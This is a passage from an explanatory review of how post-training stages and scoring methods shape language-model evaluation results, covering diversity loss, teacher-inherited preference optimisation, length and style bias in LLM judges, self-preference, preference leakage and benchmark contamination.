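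Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from each 7B Olmo 3 checkpoint, on 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

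| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

SFT removed more variety than preference optimisation did in both lines, although people often blame preference optimisation for this loss. DPO removed little from the Think model, perhaps because SFT had left little to remove. The two lines aren't fully independent, since the Instruct model started from the Think SFT checkpoint. It regained some variety when it trained on a wider range of answers. Models that went straight from the base checkpoint to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, so post-training doesn't have to cause a large loss.

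Karouzos and colleagues compare answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but this measure is imperfect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar measure with human ratings. It correlated moderately (0.42) with people's judgments of shared meaning and barely reflected similarity of form. They also traced habits, such as how a model opens and closes its answers, through two training pipelines. The habits appeared during SFT, and preference optimisation then changed some of them.

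Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model's answers vary less when it makes fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short Python tasks and 83% remained on IFEval. Most of the loss on IFEval therefore came from the model giving a narrower range of good answers.

How much the variety of a model's answers affects its benchmark score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and the finished Think model on 93%. Given 16 attempts, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. Post-training would therefore appear to add 37 points on a test with one attempt per problem, but almost none on a test with 16. DPO alone doesn't necessarily lower scores when there are many attempts. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO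 checkpoint solved more AIME problems than the SFT checkpoint even with 32 attempts at each, although its answers were less varied.

The loss of variety matters more when researchers use a model to predict how people will respond to a question, because they need the spread of answers as well as the most common one. On prompts from PRISM, which cover contested topics and values, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. But Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers were, not how well they matched real people's views, so a base model could give more varied answers and still be wrong about who believes what.

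### Preference optimisation inherited from a teacher model

Researchers often call a model "SFT only" to make clear that they used no RLHF or DPO. But if a commercial chat model wrote the training answers, that model had probably been through preference optimisation, so the new model learns to copy answers that preference optimisation helped to shape.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much the source of the answers can matter. They trained several open base models on the same set of user prompts in three ways:

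- SFT on answers from GPT-3.5.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing the better of two answers.
- SFT on answers from GPT-4.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised scores, often by more than 10 points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

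Sharma and colleagues conclude that the feedback mostly made up for a weak teacher. Each of their DPO pairs contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model being trained. Few of these answers were as good as GPT-4's, and preference training can only favour the better of the answers it is given. Copying the answers of a much better teacher was more effective, even though GPT-4 both gave the feedback and judged the test, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

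This seems to conflict with Olmo 3, where DPO helped a model that had already learned from strong teachers. But the two sets of experiments used different preference pairs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately chose very bad rejected answers, and they measured mathematics and coding as well as chat. The results suggest that preference training can still help a model that has learned from a strong teacher, but that the benefit depends heavily on how developers build the pairs.

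Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People asked to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, but they can still recognise better ones. In that case, preference training can improve a model more than it does when GPT-4 writes the answers.

SFT on GPT-4's answers may have succeeded because good examples make preference optimisation unnecessary, or because the examples passed on some of the benefit of GPT-4's own RLHF. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4 was also far more capable than GPT-3.5 for other reasons. Copying is unlikely to pass on all of that benefit, since the student is trained on answers that the teacher's training made likely but never on the ones it made unlikely.

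The Olmo results have the same problem. The Instruct models' SFT data include answers from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI chat model, so even the "before" scores may reflect some inherited preference optimisation. The measured gain from DPO is what it added to that, and it could have been larger if people had written all the SFT answers, as they did for InstructGPT. Some of the loss of variety may also have been inherited. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think model's large loss at SFT to the uniform answers of its two teachers. If the teachers' own training had narrowed their answers, the student would copy that narrowness, and the loss would be counted as an effect of SFT.

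Even the base model has had some indirect exposure to preference optimisation. In the last part of pretraining for the 7B model, about 8 billion of the 50 billion tokens were scientific documents with added exercises written by OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier chat model whose training included preference data. The exercises are a tiny share of all the training data and probably had little effect on the model's chat style, but the label "base model" no longer guarantees that a model has never learned from a preference-optimised one.

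Open model families make it possible to measure directly how a teacher's preference optimisation affects its student's scores. Researchers could have the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model answer the same prompts, then train two copies of a single base model, one on each set of answers, without putting either copy through a preference stage. Any difference in the copies' scores beyond run-to-run noise would come from the teacher's preference stage.

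## Checking whether the scoring method favours one side

Preference optimisation raised Olmo 3's chat scores far more than its knowledge scores, perhaps partly because many chat tests, like the training itself, rely on comparisons between answers. In these tests, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, and the score is how often each model wins. The win rate alone doesn't show whether a model wins more often because its answers have become more accurate or useful, or because they contain more of something that raters tend to reward, such as length, headings or a confident tone.

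Bias in the scoring method can help either side. A proprietary chat model has probably had more training in producing what raters like than an open model fine-tuned on short answers. But an open model can pick up a proprietary model's style without gaining its knowledge, and then the win rate hides much of the gap between them.

### Imitation models

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best model's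 answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

That figure counts ties as successes. Two identical models would also score 70% if raters called 40% of the comparisons a tie, so the result suggests rough parity rather than a lead. Parity with ChatGPT would still have been remarkable for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2023.

Results on tests with known answers were very different. The table shows accuracy on the factual questions in Natural Questions and a score for news summaries, based on their word overlap with a reference summary.

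| Model | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B before fine-tuning | 20 | 27.3 |
| After training on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| After training on ChatGPT answers for the tested task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

General imitation made the model worse at factual questions, did not improve it at coding, school mathematics or MMLU, and closed about a quarter of the gap on summaries. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test worked much better, but this prepares the model for the test task and is weak evidence of general ability.

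The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. One imitation model's explanation of two reinforcement-learning algorithms had an overview, a numbered list and a summary, just as ChatGPT's did, but the content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss such errors. Using GPT-4 as the judge produced the same trends.

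These models had no preference-optimisation stage, so a model can gain from raters' stylistic preferences through SFT alone. The conclusion about imitation is less well supported now, because the base models were weak by today's standards and Olmo 3 reached high scores after SFT on far more data from strong teachers. The mismatch between raters' judgements and test results still matters when interpreting win rates.

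Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, found the same mismatch across a wider set of training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Three of the datasets are clear examples of this mismatch.

| Training data | School mathematics | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
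| None | 14.5% | not tested |
| Worked reasoning examples | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| Open Assistant, conversations written by people | 15.0% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT, conversations with chat models | 27.0% | 70.5% |

The model with the best mathematics score almost never won a comparison, while the Open Assistant model won most of its comparisons although it had learned almost no mathematics. Across the 13B models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. ShareGPT's answers were nearly seven times as long as those in the reasoning data.

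Wang and colleagues reasonably doubted that GPT-4 was scoring answers only by their token count. The test prompts were open-ended requests, and a short answer in the style of a mathematics exercise may be less helpful. But expert raters disagreed with GPT-4 in one important case. GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a 7B model trained partly on GPT answers (48.6%) than to a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). When 18 researchers and students judged each answer separately, they found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often.

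### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval, the chat test that appeared in the Olmo results, compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline, a version of GPT-4, against its own standard answers after changing only the instructions. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, a difference of 41 points with the same weights.

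Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices and then removes the effect of length. With $m$ for the tested model, $b$ for the baseline and $x$ for the prompt, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(a_m - a_b + c_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (k_m - k_b)\,h_x\Big)$$

- $a_m - a_b$ is the general difference in strength between the two models, as the judge sees it.
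- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The function $\tanh$ flattens out, so each further paragraph counts for less than the one before.
- $c_m$ measures how much extra length helps this particular model.
- $h_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $k_m - k_b$ allows that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

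The corrected win rate is the average prediction when both answers have the same length, which makes the $\tanh$ term zero:

$$W_{\text{corrected}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(a_m - a_b + (k_m - k_b)\,h_x\big)\big]$$

In an invented example, a model has $a_m - a_b = -0.5$ and $c_m = 1$, and on one prompt the difficulty term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, the bracket is $-0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26$ and the model's predicted chance of winning is 57%. Without the length term, that chance falls to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

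Corrections on the real leaderboard in March 2024 could be just as large.

| Model | Average length compared with the baseline | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's open Mistral model, trained with DPO | 28% longer | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 44% shorter | 15.8% | 30.2% |

After the correction for length, the open model's 19-point lead became a tie. The correction generally helped proprietary models, and the open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

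Human raters have similar tastes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operators describe a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) that adds style to the usual ranking model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(a_A - a_B + \sum_j c_j z_j\Big), \qquad z_j = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\frac{f_{j,A} - f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A} + f_{j,B}}\Big)$$

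Here $f_{j,A}$ is the amount of style feature $j$ in model A's answer. The four features are the number of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists, and "norm" puts them on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The ranking uses the strengths $a$ and ignores the style terms.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three formatting features. If two models were equally strong, an answer longer by one unit on the common scale would therefore have a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. All three are proprietary, so a reference row with an arena rank should include a note on whether style control was applied.

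An arena score may also come from a different version of a model than the one people can use. In April 2025, the arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

### What the corrections leave in

Telling a model to be concise or detailed can change its win rate even after the scores are corrected for length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a corrected win rate of 21.6% when told to be concise, 33.8% when told to be detailed, and 30.2% with neither instruction. Some of that difference may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out things the user needs.

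The AlpacaEval correction also depends on each model's answers varying in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, its corrected score is an extrapolation, because there is no data on how it does at equal length. The arena's correction is less exposed to this problem because all models share the same style coefficients, but for the same reason it can't account for a model that uses its extra length unusually well or badly.

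Correcting for length can also remove credit for real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 judge answers that repeated the same text three times. These lost to the original answers, so length alone wasn't enough to win. Detailed answers won mainly because they contained more information. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Treating all the benefit of length as bias would penalise a model for showing useful work.

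Other features of style still affect the score. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the arena's correction to emoji and emotional tone. The effects of style also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena made rankings without style control the default again on its search leaderboard while it studied how style affected votes there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

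Neither correction makes a judge notice mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed a strong 8B model's answers in one way at a time and measured how much of its score each change removed on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an LLM judge.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
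| Tone made sarcastic and irritating | 96% |

The judge had instructions to consider correctness, yet sarcasm lowered the model's score about seven times as much as a serious error did. A single wrong fact may be hard to find in a long answer, so the result could reflect poor fact-checking as much as a preference for style. Either way, when two models are compared, the more accurate one gets little credit for its accuracy.

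### Self-preference

An LLM judge may also favour its own answers, a bias called self-preference. This matters when the judge is also the model in the reference row. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. The bias tended to be stronger where recognition was better.

The size of the effect is hard to measure, because a strong model may choose its own answer for the good reason that it is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly and a reference model had answered correctly. A vote for its own answer is then a mistake. But it might be an innocent mistake, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. To allow for this, they replaced the judge's wrong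 answer with a wrong answer from another model and measured the difference:

$$\Delta s = s(\text{judge's own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the correct one. The results for three judges on MMLU show why the second measurement is necessary.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answers | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Self-preference |
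|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

Llama 3.1 8B was just a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer. The two larger models did favour their own answers, although these figures are based on only 50 to 60 questions each. Across all experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the self-preference found by older methods to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

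An uncertain judge makes mistakes in both directions, which pulls win rates towards 50% and makes the gap between the models look smaller. Self-preference shifts the result in favour of the judge's own model. A more capable judge can reduce the uncertainty, but removing self-preference requires a judge that isn't one of the models being compared.

A judge model may not always favour its own answers. In the same experiments, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which measures the bias on pairs of answers of equal quality, also allows for judges that mark their own answers down. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract a standard self-preference penalty from the reference row.

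### Preference leakage

A fine-tuned open model can benefit from a related bias. If the judge's maker also supplied the model's training answers, the open model may have learned the habits that the judge likes, along with any preference optimisation it inherited from its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge:

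- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from base models to avoid habits from earlier chat training. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

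For teachers A and B, let $W_{AB}$ be the win rate that judge B gives to A's student. The leakage score is the average of two relative differences:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar W_A}{\bar W_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right), \qquad \bar W_A = \frac{W_{AA} + W_{AB}}{2}$$

$\bar W_B$ is the same average for B's student. If each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, both averages are 50% and the score is 24%. This score is close to the result for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

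| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row measure disagreement between two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The scores would be this low if neither judge were biased, but also if both had the same bias. Someone who replaced a GPT-4o judge with Llama 3.3 might therefore get the same result and wrongly conclude that the first judge was unbiased.

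Using a different model from the same family reduced the problem but did not always remove it. These figures are for Mistral student models whose training data traced back to GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
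| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

The training method also made a large difference. SFT on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, whereas DPO with the teacher choosing between the student's own answers gave 5.2%. This makes sense if the main route is copying, because in DPO the student was never trained on text that the teacher had written. A related judge may therefore help an "SFT only" model more than a preference-optimised one.

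Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. The judges rarely did better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so a judge can favour a student without recognising it. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

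### One vendor in every role

A single vendor's models often supply the training signal, the baseline answers and the judge. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), which presents a new alternative to DPO, uses this kind of setup. In one set of experiments, GPT-4 had scored the training answers. For the Arena-Hard test, an earlier GPT-4 wrote the baseline answers and GPT-4o judged. The paper mainly compares the new method with DPO, so much of the bias should affect both sides. It also reports tests with fixed answers, including school mathematics.

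The setup is riskier when researchers compare a fine-tuned model with both its starting checkpoint and the vendor's own model. In an invented example, the vendor's model wrote the SFT data, and the judge comes from the same vendor. Self-preference lowers the score of any opponent of the vendor's model by 5 points, while leakage raises the fine-tuned model's score by 8 points.

| Win rate against the vendor's model | Unbiased raters | Vendor's judge |
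|---|---|---|
| Open model before fine-tuning | 25% | 20% |
| Open model after fine-tuning | 40% | 43% |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 15 points | 23 points |

The fine-tuned model's score is off by only 3 points, because the two biases partly cancel. The measured gain from fine-tuning is off by 8 points, because self-preference lowers both open models' scores equally and cancels out when they are subtracted, while leakage raises only the score of the model that learned from the vendor's answers. So even the comparison with the right controlled baseline, which should be the most reliable in the paper, can exaggerate the effect of the training.

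Fixing this requires a different judge. Replacing only the reference row would leave the training data sharing a source with the judge, and the fine-tuned model would keep its 8 points.

### Checks before believing the score

The judge should come from a different model family than the reference model and every model that wrote or scored the training data. Two such judges are better than one, since any single judge may happen to share the original judge's preferences. Some judges give higher win rates than others, so it is better to compare the gaps between models than the raw win rates. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the same leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus always ranked above Mistral Large, but its lead was 7.7 points with a GPT-4 judge, 15.1 with Claude itself and 2.0 with Mistral Large, so only the order was safe to report.

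If the winner changes with the judge, the paper shouldn't name a winner. If the gain from fine-tuning shrinks under unrelated judges, the smaller figure is the safer estimate. Rewording the judge's instructions is a poor substitute for using a different judge. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, Li and colleagues found that rewording did not reduce the bias towards models trained on GPT-4's outputs, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it by more than half.

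One way to compare answers of similar length is to keep only the prompts where the two answers differ in length by, say, less than 10%. These prompts may be unusual, so it is better to prepare reference answers of several lengths and use the one closest in length to the tested model's answer. Hu and colleagues tested the open model Tülu 2 this way before and after DPO. DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than on the ordinary test.

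If a model's lead disappears when answers of equal length are compared, the lead depended on writing more. This shows that raters preferred the longer answers, but concluding that those answers were better requires other evidence. If hardly any pairs have similar lengths, a length-corrected score is unreliable too, and it makes sense to rerun both models with an instruction about length.

The comparison should also include tests with checkable answers that cover the abilities the chat prompts call for, such as factual knowledge if people will ask the model for facts. A second preference test adds much less. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Some multiple-choice tests are scored using token probabilities, which proprietary services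 withhold, so these tests need rewriting first.

If the win rate rises but accuracy stays the same, the results show only that raters prefer the answers, not that the answers are better. That may still be a worthwhile gain for a writing assistant, where tone and layout are part of the job. If accuracy falls, as it did for the imitation model on factual questions, the loss should be reported alongside the win rate. If the gap to the proprietary model is small in chat but large on checkable tests, that strongly suggests style is hiding a difference in ability.

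Experts should grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They should judge whether each answer is acceptable before choosing between the two. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared crowd workers, experts and language models on deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias towards answers with factual errors. Expertise alone may not be enough when raters work quickly, so the experts also need time to check facts.

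Suppose experts and an LLM judge compare the same 100 pairs.

| | Judge picks the open model | Judge picks the proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the open model (40 pairs) | 36 | 4 |
| Experts prefer the proprietary model (60 pairs) | 18 | 42 |

The judge gives the open model a win rate of 54%, and the experts give it 40%. The judge wrongly favours the open model in 18 of the 60 cases where the experts prefer the proprietary model (30%), and wrongly favours the proprietary model in 4 of the 40 cases where they prefer the open model (10%). Li and colleagues call the difference between these rates the error bias, which is 20 percentage points here. If the rates had been equal, the judge would have been inaccurate but not biased towards either model.

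With a sample of only 100, the experts' 40% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. The 14-point difference between the judge and the experts is firmer evidence, with an interval of roughly 5 to 23 points, because both rated the same pairs. That is enough reason to drop the claim that the open model wins, but finding out how far behind it is would take more expert ratings. If the experts often disagree with each other, more ratings from the same people may not answer that question, and the fair conclusion is that the two models are too close to separate on these prompts.

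## Checking how well each model was prepared for the test task

Even with an unbiased judge, a comparison can mislead if only one of the models was trained for the test task. Many papers fine-tune a small open model on thousands of examples of a task, then compare it with a large proprietary model that gets only a prompt. The proprietary model may also have an advantage, because its undisclosed training data may include similar tasks or the test questions themselves.

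### A fine-tuned model against a prompted one

In *Laboratory-Scale AI*, the 2024 comparison of open and closed models mentioned earlier, Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues used this design for three tasks, including fact-checking. Each fact-checking item pairs a claim about the climate with a piece of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or isn't enough to settle it. The open models, all chat versions, were fine-tuned with one pass through 4,298 training examples on a single cheap graphics processor. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, got only a prompt. The table shows accuracy on 1,535 test items.

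| Model | Three examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 72% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 74% |
| Falcon 7B | 16% | 73% |

Fine-tuned Mistral scored 75% and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. If their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 6 points, so the two were roughly level. Running the fine-tuned Mistral on the whole test cost 29 cents, while GPT-4-Turbo cost $2.60 even without examples in the prompt.

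The result doesn't show that Mistral was the stronger model. OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-4-Turbo only through an experimental programme, so Wolfe and colleagues couldn't give it the same training. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 21 points from fine-tuning, and GPT-4-Turbo might have gained too. But the dataset was public, so OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4-Turbo on part of it.

The scores also moved much closer together. The four models that were later trained scored between 16% and 59% with three examples in the prompt, and between 73% and 75% after training. Differences in the models' climate knowledge probably don't explain much of the original spread. Llama 2's low score, for instance, is about what a model would get by giving nearly every claim the same label, so Llama 2 may mainly have needed training in how to use the three labels.

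### Seeing the test questions and practising the task

A model can be prepared for a test in two ways that have different effects. Test-item contamination means that the training data include questions from the test, perhaps with their answers. Training on the test task means that the data include similar material, such as multiple-choice exercises with the same layout, but not the test questions themselves. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the test task by including GSM-8K training problems in its pretraining data.

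Memorising a test question helps a model with that question and perhaps a few similar ones. Practising the task also helps it with new questions of the same kind, which is often what users want. Researchers generally treat contamination with test questions as a fault, but training a model for the work it will do is legitimate. It becomes a problem when someone attributes the resulting lead to a better model or training method.

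There is good evidence of contamination in proprietary models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with known fixes. Some tasks required function names that the prompt never gave, which would have helped any model that had seen the original fix. Models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but the two tests use different tasks, so leaked answers may explain only part of the drop.

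Outsiders can rarely measure contamination directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined 30 developers' main models with results published before September 2024. For only nine had the developers released enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap. Without that information, researchers can give a model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the text word for word. A match is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of one proves little, because the developer may have trained the model not to repeat its training data.

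Another approach is to compare a model's results on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, did this with 12 models and 16 classification datasets. On the older datasets, the models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Older-style models fine-tuned on each dataset did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the newer datasets weren't harder. Prior exposure is therefore a likely explanation, though release dates can't show whether a model was trained on leaked test questions or on similar ones.

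A recent release date doesn't guarantee that a test is new to a proprietary model. One dataset in the study came out after the official data-collection dates of the GPT-3 models, yet later versions did very well on it. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on what they sent.

Open models fine-tuned on public chat data need the same checks. Li and Flanigan found 33 examples of one of their test tasks in the training data for Vicuna, an early open chat model. Vicuna scored 10.6 points above its starting model on that task. But it gained almost as much on another task with no examples in that data, so finding task examples in a training set doesn't show how much they helped.

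### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) estimated the effect of preparation without access to the models' training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, they fine-tuned every model on the same large amount of task data, then checked whether newer models still did better.

They started with 56 base models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on MMLU and GSM-8K. They then divided the models by whether training took place before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Newer models often use more computing power, so a regression compared old and new models at equal compute:

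$$A = \alpha \max(0,\; \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy as a fraction.
- $C$ is its pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- $c_e$ is the level of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing, and $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy rises after that.
- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
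- $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation.

Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of the older Llama 2 70B but trained on 7.5 times as much text, so the two used similar amounts of compute. The first term is therefore about the same for both, and any general advantage of being newer appears in $\theta$. Across all the models, newer ones led older ones at similar compute by about 7 points on MMLU ($\theta$ = 0.073) and 19 points on GSM-8K ($\theta$ = 0.191).

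Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next fine-tuned every model on the same data, with three passes through it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM-8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. On MMLU, the estimate of that lead fell to −0.5 points.

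The GSM-8K result is less precise. In a related analysis in the same paper, the estimated remaining difference is zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The data are therefore consistent with a lead of up to about 6 points for either group, which is well below the original 19-point difference.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, which gave those models a lead over the rest similar to newer models' lead. The lead disappeared when both groups were trained further on the same data.

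Another experiment helps to separate the effect of practice on the test task from that of leaked questions. The ARC and HellaSwag tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions hadn't changed, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for a lead that appeared only in the new format. When the researchers instead scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, the newer models' lead disappeared.

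Equal training didn't always eliminate the newer models' lead. It reduced the lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH. Both leads remained statistically significant. The training data may have been a poor match for MMLU Pro, since most of the training questions had four options and MMLU Pro has ten. When the experimenters cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But newer models may also be better at hard problems in ways that this amount of training doesn't offset.

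The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of extra training can close the gap. The same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, although their initial gap was smaller. This doesn't mean the original leads were fake. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format, and a newer model that learned mathematics during pretraining really can solve more problems. But the 18-point gap in the invented table is about the size of the GSM-8K lead that vanished, so preparation alone could plausibly produce it.

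### Train-before-test and model rankings

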